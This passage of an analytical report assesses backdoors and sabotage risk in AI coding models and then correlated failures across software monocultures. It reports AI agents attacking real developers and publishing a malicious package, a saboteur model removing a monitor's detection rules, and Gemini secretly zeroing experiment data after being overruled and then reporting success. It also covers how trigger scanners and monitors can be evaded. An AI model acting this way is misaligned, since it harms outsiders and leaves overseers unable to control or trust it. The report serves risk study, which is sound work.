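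But the researchers had put the true trigger on the list of candidates. The experiment therefore shows that a tester could often recognise a trigger after trying it, which is much easier than finding one. At 150 runs per candidate, testing every one-token trigger from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would take 22.5 million runs, which is feasible. However, there are 22.5 billion possible two-token phrases, and each would also need 150 runs. A trigger can also be a topic or a style of writing, which no list of short strings would cover.

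Recognising the trigger among candidate strings was also unreliable. In one case the trigger ranked first, but this meant little because 97% of the random candidates also produced the harmful behaviour. In other cases the trigger ranked below jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model past its safety rules without any backdoor. Measuring how each string affected the model's internal calculations helped to distinguish the trigger from the jailbreaks.

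Hughes and colleagues also tried three gradient-based searches, which use the model's internal calculations to improve a string step by step. None recovered the planted trigger, and they tended to find jailbreaks instead. No method in the benchmark revealed every backdoor. The benchmark's backdoors made models answer dangerous requests, mislabel them as safe or express negative opinions, so the results may not apply to backdoors that make an agent write insecure code.

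A scanner from Microsoft generates its own candidate triggers. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training text, then checks whether any fragment affects the model as a trigger would. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed answer and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. Among six models backdoored to produce insecure code, the scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most, but not all.

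The scanner depends on that memorisation, but *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak signs of it in the researchers' own backdoored model. Their method trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. This tends to reveal subjects close to the trigger, which gives an investigator a starting point. Here too the researchers helped the method a little, by including some test prompts related to the triggers.

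### Reading a trigger without running the model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) showed that a tester can sometimes find a trigger without running the suspect model. The method applies to models fine-tuned (trained further) from a known original. The tester subtracts the original's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference responds to each token in the vocabulary. The tester then compares those scores with scores from several clean fine-tuned models, because ordinary fine-tuning also makes some tokens stand out.

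The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Nobody had supplied the trigger as a candidate, which makes this a harder test than ToxScreen's. However, the models were very small (fewer than a billion parameters) and had learned only to answer simple questions about capital cities.

The method also failed against an attacker who adapted to it. When Khilar trained models to hide the signal, the method recovered none of their triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Good results against ordinary backdoors are therefore weak evidence that the method would work against an attacker who knows about it.

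The method also needs a trustworthy original. If someone had poisoned the original during pretraining, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, both sets of weights would contain the backdoor and the subtraction would largely cancel it. Khilar's approach therefore best suits a company that downloads an altered copy of a model it already trusts.

### Training data and the limits of detection

Having the training data helps less than one might expect, because filters can miss poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer*, even having another model reword every answer didn't reliably remove the poison. Audits of the finished model sometimes revealed the attack, but they did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger. The training data is probably more useful for following up a suspicion, such as when a scan of the weights suggests a trigger. The developer can then search the data for that trigger and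 see what the model learned to do in response.

Theory gives some support for continuing to look for a planted trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker works only through the labels on poisoned examples, the trigger rule can always be reconstructed. Training a model to recognise a trigger is a way of learning the rule behind it, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and recover the rule. The proof assumes that the defender has those examples, though, and getting them is usually the hard part.

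The outlook for detection is worse if the attacker controls the whole training process. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a model's trainer can plant backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with all the weights. The proof covers a class of feedforward networks and doesn't show that anyone could do the same to a coding agent. Still, it is a reason to doubt that any scanner will catch everything an insider could plant.

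### An audit of deliberate saboteurs

Anthropic has tested whether its checks would catch a model trained to harm the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. They trained three copies on examples of sabotage and a fourth on harmless documents. The fourth copy and the starting model were the two benign models.

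An automated program then put the models through about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results. The researcher classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for deception. It removed the program's detection rules and reported that the problem was fixed.

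The automated program flagged only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It usually scored individual acts of sabotage correctly, but the evidence was lost when it averaged the scores across thousands of conversations. The benign models also made the saboteurs harder to distinguish, because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Anyone who commissions an audit should ask whether a person read the most suspicious conversations, since an average score can hide a few very serious ones.

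These saboteurs were relatively easy to catch because Anthropic hadn't trained them to hide and they sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to the company. In another conversation, a saboteur correctly refused an unauthorised request, but its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and the possibility that refusing might earn it more freedom later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. The experiment didn't test models that recognise an audit and behave well until it is over. It also didn't measure how often a model might sabotage work without being trained to, which the next section covers.

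### What a clean result means

If a tester runs 100,000 random prompts and sees no harmful answers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 3 in 100,000 for prompts of that kind. Over a billion similar uses, that would still allow up to about 30,000 harmful answers.

A scan for backdoors can lower the risk further, but only for the types of backdoor it can detect. If 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor and a scan finds half of them without false alarms, 50 of the 9,950 models that pass still have one. A clean result therefore reduces the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.5%. If the attacker used a method the scan can't detect, the chance remains 1%.

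Finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found that models of code commonly pick up trigger-like behaviour from biases in ordinary training data. The cause matters when deciding whether to look for an attacker, but a customer whose code is at risk should stop using the model either way.

Customers of closed models can't run any of the tests that need weights. They have to trust that the supplier ran them, that the tests would have found a real backdoor, and that the model they are using is the one that passed. A supplier can support the claim about detection by planting backdoors in some copies of its model and asking auditors to identify those copies, much as Anthropic did with its saboteurs. It should then publish how many the auditors found, how many clean copies they wrongly flagged, and whether any of the backdoors affected code.

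Testers should also record the exact model version with every result. All three of Anthropic's saboteurs came from a benign model, so a clean result for that model would not have revealed them. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, later training on clean data made a backdoor much more visible. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger, so a model could pass every test and become harmful when a customer trains it further. An organisation should repeat its tests after any further training.

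Customers who test through a product should also log which model gave each answer. Security tests are especially likely to trigger a handover like the one from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, so some results may come from a model the customer didn't mean to test.

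## Judging whether a model might sabotage code unprompted

A model with no planted trigger may still harm a codebase, because ordinary training can leave it with bad tendencies that nobody intended.

### How training could leave such a tendency

During part of post-training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each result, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The score often depends only on the result. If the program checks only that the tests for auth.ts pass, a model that deletes a failing test scores as well as one that repairs the login code. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking. Over thousands of tasks, it could teach a model to keep going when the permitted methods fail and to treat rules as obstacles to get around.

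Such a model uses harmful means to reach a goal that its user assigned. It is most likely to do so when a task is hard or blocked, and the damage is usually connected to the task, such as a disabled check or a password used without permission. Training could also produce a model with a lasting aim of its own, which it would pursue across tasks and users. That model might put a security hole into an easy piece of work, and it would have a reason to hide the hole from later reviewers.

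A model might show either tendency only in some situations. A podcast summary by Qureshi describes how a model can pass standard safety tests and still misbehave in situations the testers didn't know to try.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The clearest case of an agent using harmful means comes from a cybersecurity exercise run in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

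| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Counting runs measures frequency better than counting actions, because a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. The five other models averaged about nine runs each, too few to show that they are safer.

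In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to place malicious code in a real open-source project and deceive a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm but says several attempts came close to succeeding.

The conditions were unusual. The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. That error can't explain every case, because the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

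UK AISI concludes that the agent acted to complete its task. The institute saw few events under very specific conditions, and doesn't know how likely the behaviour is elsewhere or when the agent understood that its actions were real. It found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. This concealment served its assigned task, so an investigator can't conclude from concealment alone that an agent had a goal of its own.

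The institute then searched about 40,000 transcripts of its past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of being tested. In the second case, some of the improvement could disappear in ordinary work.

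### Four more incidents and the search for a cause

Anthropic (2026) had examined four incidents from other cybersecurity exercises before it reviewed the institute's transcripts. In each, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. This supply-chain attack succeeded, unlike the one in the institute's test.

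Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The company later decided it had relied too heavily on the model's own account. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

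In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Explicitly stating what is off limits may therefore help a great deal with one model and very little with another.

Anthropic identified two faults, recklessness in pursuit of a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Those findings cover only these four incidents. The agents in the institute's test did coordinate, and one tried to hide what it had done.

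Researchers looked for a cause in training, but the results were inconclusive. They found biased reasoning in transcripts from the stage that rewards successful results, but it didn't become more common as that stage went on. This is some evidence against the simplest reward-hacking explanation, at least for this behavior. Adding more exercises in good conduct to the training did reduce biased reasoning.

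In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did better, taking a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the 30% could overstate how often they would harm real systems. However, Mythos 5 had made the same statement about systems that were real.

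### A model that secretly changed an experiment

In the incidents, the models were trying to do what someone had asked. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four simulated case studies, including one in which a model worked against its instructions. The other three concern helping with fraud, mislabelling transcripts and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

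In the code-changing case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project at an AI laboratory. The team was about to train a model in a way that would reduce its capacity for introspection. Records in the simulated workspace showed that Gemini had objected, and that the project lead had overruled it and restricted its right to post. Gemini secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so the training ran normally but didn't produce the intended change. It then reported a successful run and admitted the substitution only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved data.

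Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models:

| Model | Secret changes | Unauthorised changes that the model disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

The six models missing from this table made no secret changes either. Most of the models interfered without permission in at least a quarter of their runs, but told the team. A disclosed change is much easier to reverse, although an organisation that needs its agents to follow instructions would still count it as a failure.

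With only 20 runs, the rates are imprecise. Gemini's 11 secret changes are consistent with a true rate between about 34% and 74%, and a model that made none could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. The researchers also looked for a scenario that produced bad behaviour, testing their adjustments mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results are a poor basis for ranking models.

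In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. It made secret changes in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is too small to show that suspecting a test affected Gemini's behaviour, but these runs don't rule out an effect.

This comes closer than anything in the incidents to showing that the model had its own aim, because the sabotage defeated the assigned task. It still doesn't show a lasting aim, because Gemini learned of its earlier objections from messages the test supplied, and a different workspace might have given it nothing to object to.

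Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, however, describes tests in which none of four Claude models sabotaged simulated safety research unprompted. Claude models also made no secret changes in the Gemini scenario, but two sets of simulations can't rule out rare sabotage, or sabotage by a model that recognises it is being tested.

### Anthropic's argument about code backdoors

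A laboratory that uses a model to write its own software has particular reason to worry about the model having a lasting aim, because the model could leave backdoors in the code for a later misaligned model to use. Such backdoors are one of eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers in its risk reports.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Its general argument has four steps, which apply to backdoors along with the other routes:

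1. Experience with earlier models, and with the incentives in training, gives little reason to expect a dangerous lasting goal.
2. Tests before release found no such goal and only limited misbehaviour that depended on context.
3. The model wasn't capable enough to have undermined those tests.
4. It had limited ability to reason without leaving a written trace, or to carry out long software tasks reliably.

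Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and the code changes it proposed. It rated the risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had reached almost the same conclusion about the company's summer 2025 models.

The third and fourth steps depend on the model's limitations, so they need rechecking for each more capable model. The February report considers serious harm very unlikely if people closely review the work of unreliable models, but "highly plausible" if models routinely do major technical work with very little oversight.

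METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most with the second step, because the model might have recognised that it was in a test and because METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed.

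METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is better evidence against reckless behaviour than against backdoors, because a backdoor causes no incident until someone uses it.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally. The rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low".

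Anthropic explained the change by citing the recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, but said that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Next Web concludes that the change reflects uncertainty and not new evidence. That distinction is too sharp, because the incidents were new evidence about how well Anthropic could predict and notice what its models do.

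In the August argument, expected harm is the product of three factors: the probability that a form of misalignment occurs, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the factors.

A more serious objection is to the claim that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, which Anthropic relies on to treat a lack of observed sabotage as evidence that there was none. As thezvi points out, Anthropic failed to notice that Claude could reach the internet in roughly 141,000 test runs, including those that led to three break-ins. It found out only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI, although the models in those runs weren't trying to hide. The episode weakens the argument that Anthropic would have noticed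 a backdoor, though it doesn't show that any model has planted one.

Outside checks on the August rating have been limited. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's, which should make later reviews more informative.

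### Laboratory code and customers' code

Anthropic's "low" rating covers the risk of catastrophes, mainly those that could begin with work inside an AI developer. It does not estimate how often Claude sabotages a customer's project. A model could ruin an online shop by leaving a security hole in its payment system, and the rating would not change.

The August report argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside Anthropic. This is plausible, since few customers give a model access to the training of its successors. But the argument has little bearing on smaller harms. Anthropic also acknowledged in February that it knew less about how outsiders used its models than about use inside the company.

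| Evidence | Setting | What it means for a customer |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's incident and Anthropic's four | Cybersecurity exercises without the usual filters | An agent may attack outsiders to finish a task, so a customer may receive bad code from someone else's agent |
| Gemini's secret change | Simulated AI laboratory | A model may alter work that it objects to, though ordinary software seldom raises such objections |
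| Anthropic's risk ratings | Mainly work inside an AI developer | No rate for ordinary projects |
| Anthropic's log of overeager actions | Real work inside Anthropic | The closest match to everyday coding, and a reason to expect deleted branches more than hidden backdoors |

The first row shows that avoiding a model doesn't fully protect an organisation from it. Installing the package from PyPI exposed the 15 systems, whichever coding agent their owners used.

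This behavior has also occurred outside a test. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution. The agent then published an attack on the maintainer to try to reverse the decision. The attack harmed a person, not the code, but it resembles the institute's incident because in both cases the agent targeted someone who had blocked its task.

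Product safeguards make the worst of this behaviour less likely in ordinary use. When Anthropic tested them on its three main incidents, the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three, and the classifier that reviews commands in Claude Code would have stopped two. Fable 5 is the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5, which, according to iTnews, Anthropic offers only by invitation and without those filters. Unless Anthropic shows otherwise, it is prudent to assume that Fable 5 has similar tendencies behind its filters. The filters are meant to catch hacking, so they may do little to stop an agent from deleting a failing test.

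An organisation can test whether an agent will break a rule to finish a task. It should give the agent an ordinary coding task that it can't finish within its permissions, and state clearly that it must not exceed them. The agent should work in a disposable copy of a project with no credentials or network access. The organisation should record how often the agent breaks the rule instead of reporting that it is stuck, and should run common tasks far more than 20 times. The test can't show whether a model has a lasting aim, because a model with one might behave perfectly during the test.

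### What shared weights change

Every copy of a model has the same tendencies, but not every copy will act on them. Anthropic's unreleased research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but it continued in most of the reruns that researchers started from points in the same transcript. A team that has used a model for months without trouble may have been lucky, or may never have given it a task that brought out a harmful tendency.

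Copies can also influence one another. In the institute's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the exercise. It also left reusable material, which later agents found and used. The nine Mythos 5 runs that went out of bounds were therefore not independent failures, and the 21% rate might have been lower if each agent had started with nothing from the others.

Something similar happened on a larger scale at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated how the company's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A longer report from METR (2026) describes a typical agent as finding the board and then joining the attack. Neither case proves that the agents behaved alike because they shared weights. The agents within each case may also have had similar tasks and obstacles,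 and a different model might have accepted the same invitation.

A model's tendency to sabotage code may carry over to later versions. Qureshi describes an experiment in which a model trained to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both had the same base model. A developer that trains a new model on an old one's output could therefore pass on a harmful tendency without seeing it in the data. The lower rates in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 show that new models don't always inherit such tendencies.

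Shared weights have one large advantage for defenders. Catching one dishonest contractor says little about the others, but a fault found in one copy of a model is a warning to everyone who uses it. Suppose that reviewers notice 1% of harmful actions. A company whose agents take five such actions has about a 5% chance of noticing any of them. If all the model's users together experience 500, the chance that somebody notices at least one is

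1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The developer can then warn its customers, add a filter and retrain the model.

This calculation assumes that each action has an independent chance of discovery, but some faults may be hard to detect wherever they occur. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack on PyPI because the reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. If the same argument misleads the same monitor every time, 500 actions are no more likely to be discovered than one.

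Incidents can also go undetected for months. Anthropic identified its fourth incident in August, though it had happened in January 2026. A hidden vulnerability in a customer's code could be exploited for just as long before a warning arrived, and the warning would come only if someone had recognised and reported the first case.

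## Estimating how many users would fail at once

The rates in earlier sections give the average number of users a fault would harm, but not how that harm would be spread over time. Faults might harm ten users every month in one group, while in another they harm nobody for eight years and then a thousand users in an afternoon. The averages are about the same, but the second pattern is much harder to prepare for. Security researchers argued over this problem in 2003, when the shared software was Microsoft Windows.

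### The case against a Windows monoculture

In a monoculture, many users rely on the same software or model, so they all share any flaw in it. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Windows had become a monoculture and that this endangered society. It cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. A trade group that had long criticised Microsoft published the report.

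They begin with the two ways an attack on computers can threaten a whole country. It can hit something unique and indispensable, such as an airport's flight control, or it can spread from machine to machine. A country can protect a few unique systems by spending heavily on them, but it can't do that for millions of home and office computers whose owners know little about security. If nearly all of those computers have the same flaw, a worm that exploits it will work on almost any of them it reaches.

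A backup server protects a company against a random breakdown, because two servers are unlikely to break on the same day. But an attack that works on the main server also works on an identical backup. Geer and colleagues therefore recommended using more than one kind of system, as farmers grow more than one crop.

They didn't expect patches to close the gap. Microsoft had issued 39 by mid-September 2003, more than one a week. Many ordinary users never installed them, and the operators of critical systems couldn't risk installing them casually.

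Their main proposal was a rule that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer Office on Linux and Mac, so that customers could leave Windows more easily. They saw little value in splitting the company into operating system and applications businesses, because that would create two monopolies. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, Geer says that an all-Linux monoculture "would be just as bad". The day after the report appeared, he no longer had a job at @Stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft.

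Under the 50% rule, a flaw in one of two systems could still stop half the hospitals in a country, so Geer and colleagues went too far when they wrote that the rule would "moot monoculture risk".

### The replies

Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, questioned two of the argument's central terms, "cascading failures" and "essentially the same software". The second has to cover all of a product's versions and configurations.

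Aucsmith also answered Geer directly in Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*, where he argued that diversity has a cost. An airline standardises its fleet because that makes it cheaper to buy, run and maintain, even though one design defect is then more likely to ground the whole fleet. The comparison works well for a single company but less well for a country. Passengers of a grounded airline can switch to a rival that flies a different aircraft, but not if every airline has chosen the same one.

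In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Schneier reconsiders the 2003 report he co-authored. He still calls monoculture dangerous but finds three flaws in the original analysis. First, computers that run the same system differ in their firewalls, settings and patches, which is partly why the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes money and expertise, and one system that experts have locked down is safer than two that nobody on the staff knows well. Third, two systems are little better than one, since the diversity that protects South American potato farmers comes from growing hundreds of varieties. He adds that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

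Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance of a disastrous flaw in a given year, and the flaws are independent. A company that uses one system has a 10% chance of losing all its computers. If it divides them equally between two systems, the chance of losing them all falls to 1%, but it now has an 18% chance of losing half. Either way, the average loss is 10% of its computers. Using two systems is worth the extra expense only if losing all the computers is much more than twice as bad as losing half.

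The 1% estimate also depends on nobody trying to cause both failures. Cowan (2003) pointed out in a message to a security mailing list, *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, that an intelligent adversary can defeat two different systems with roughly twice the effort of defeating one. Diversity is therefore a better defence against accidents than against a well-funded attacker.

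One supplier can sometimes build diversity into a single product. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to make it more resilient to viruses and worms. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer felt vindicated by Microsoft's direction but insisted that the risks of its near-monoculture had not changed.

### Three failures compared

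On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm began spreading through the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. It exploited weak passwords and flaws in network programs that came with Berkeley Unix, and it ran on only two makes of machine. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites press accounts of about 6,000 infected computers and a Harvard researcher's estimate of 1,000 to 3,000. The higher number has a weak basis because, as *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) explains, MIT staff had guessed that 10% of the university's 2,000 machines were infected, and reporters applied that percentage to the whole internet.

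About three-quarters of the computers on the internet ran some version of Unix. A count of Unix machines would therefore have put some 45,000 at risk, at least seven times as many as failed. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that "Diversity is good", because most machines were never in danger. (Geer, then a manager at MIT, had helped to collect copies of the worm from infected workstations.)

Programmers at Berkeley posted patches by late the next day, and most sites had removed the worm within two days. Many sites had disconnected from the network, which protected them but slowed the repair. One early warning with advice on stopping the worm took 20 hours to get past a mail relay, probably because the relay was offline.

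The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Their fuller account, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), finds that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 in all. The worm carried no destructive program, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing cash machines to fail and airlines to cancel flights. Administrators began filtering the traffic within an hour, but by then nearly every vulnerable machine was infected.

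ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) argued against comparing software monocultures to crops, because blighted potatoes are lost, while programmers work around the clock on a patch when a worm starts spreading. Its example, the Slammer worm, is a poor one, because Microsoft had released the patch six months before the worm spread and the victims hadn't installed it.

Slammer also weakens the case for a limit on market share. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm this fast could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour, so unpopular software was no longer a safe choice.

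**The CrowdStrike outage.** CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty file that made Windows machines crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the crashes to a bug in the program that checked such files before release. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the main software, but this setting didn't cover updates of this kind, which CrowdStrike didn't release in stages. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected.

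CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected an estimated 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft figure quoted by TechTarget. Withdrawing it prevented new crashes, but according to CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*, a machine that kept crashing before it could download the correction needed someone to start it in a recovery mode and repair it. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes the release stages and further checks that the company later added.

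| Case | What the failed machines shared | How many failed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Berkeley Unix programs on two makes of computer | 1,000 to 6,000, or 2% to 10% of the internet | Disconnection and patches, mostly within two days |
| Slammer, 2003 | An unpatched flaw in SQL Server | At least 75,000, including over 90% of vulnerable machines in ten minutes | It ran out of new victims; filters later cut the traffic |
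| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One security program on Windows, and one bad file | About 8.5 million, under 1% of Windows machines | Withdrawal after 78 minutes, then repairs, some by hand |

As Aucsmith and Schneier argued, a product's name is a poor guide to how many of its users will fail. But the Slammer worm showed that little protection remains once machines share the exact flaw and an attacker can reach them. An estimate should therefore count users of the affected version and setup, not everyone who uses the product.

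The number of machines affected also doesn't fully measure the harm. The 2024 outage affected less than 1% of Windows computers, yet it halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies, because those organisations were CrowdStrike customers. A limit based on share of all Windows computers would not have identified CrowdStrike as a danger.

### The arithmetic of failing together

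Suppose each of n users has a probability p of failing during some period. If each user scores 1 for failing and 0 otherwise, the number of failures is the sum of the scores. The average number of failures is therefore np, whether or not users tend to fail together.

The spread around that average does depend on whether they fail together. The usual measure of spread is the variance, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly how far a typical result falls from the average. Each user's score has variance p(1−p). Let r be the correlation between any two users' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Each pair then has a covariance of r × p(1−p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances, counting each pair twice, so

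variance = np(1−p) + n(n−1) × r × p(1−p) = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)r].

The correlation is multiplied by n−1, so even a small one matters when there are many users. For 1,000 users who each have a 1% chance of failing:

| Correlation r | If one user fails, the chance that another particular user does | Average failures | Standard deviation | Average loss if k failures cost k² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 3 | 110 |
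| 0.01 | 2% | 10 | 10 | 209 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 10 | 32 | 1,099 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 99 | 10,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 is hard to notice from any two users, but it more than triples the standard deviation of the number of failures. At a correlation of 1, there is a 99% chance that nobody fails and a 1% chance that everybody does.

The last column shows that correlation raises the average loss when losses grow faster than the number of failures. If every failure caused the same loss, the average loss would be the same in all four rows. If the total loss instead grows with the square of the number of failures, the average is ten times as high at a correlation of 0.1 as at 0, and about 90 times as high at 1.

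Squaring is only an illustration, but costs can grow faster than the number of victims. Specialists who repair ten companies in a week can't repair a thousand, and customers of a failed supplier can't turn to a competitor that has failed too. Other costs grow more slowly than the number of victims. Once the MIT and Berkeley teams had worked out how the Morris worm operated, nobody else had to. An assessor should consider which costs are largest before assuming that simultaneous failures are worse than the same number of separate ones.

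The formula also doesn't give the chance that a particular number of users will fail at once. A correlation of 0.1 could mean a 9% chance of a year in which about 109 users fail, with no failures in other years. It could also mean a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 fail, with mostly independent failures otherwise. Both patterns have the same average and standard deviation, but an insurer would need about nine times as much money to cover the worst year in the second.

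Dividing users among model families reduces the spread but not the average. Suppose that the correlation is 0.1 within a family and zero between families, an optimistic assumption that the next section examines:

| How the 1,000 users divide | Concentration index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One family | 1 | 32 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.58 | 24 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 22 |
| Ten equal families | 0.1 | 10 |

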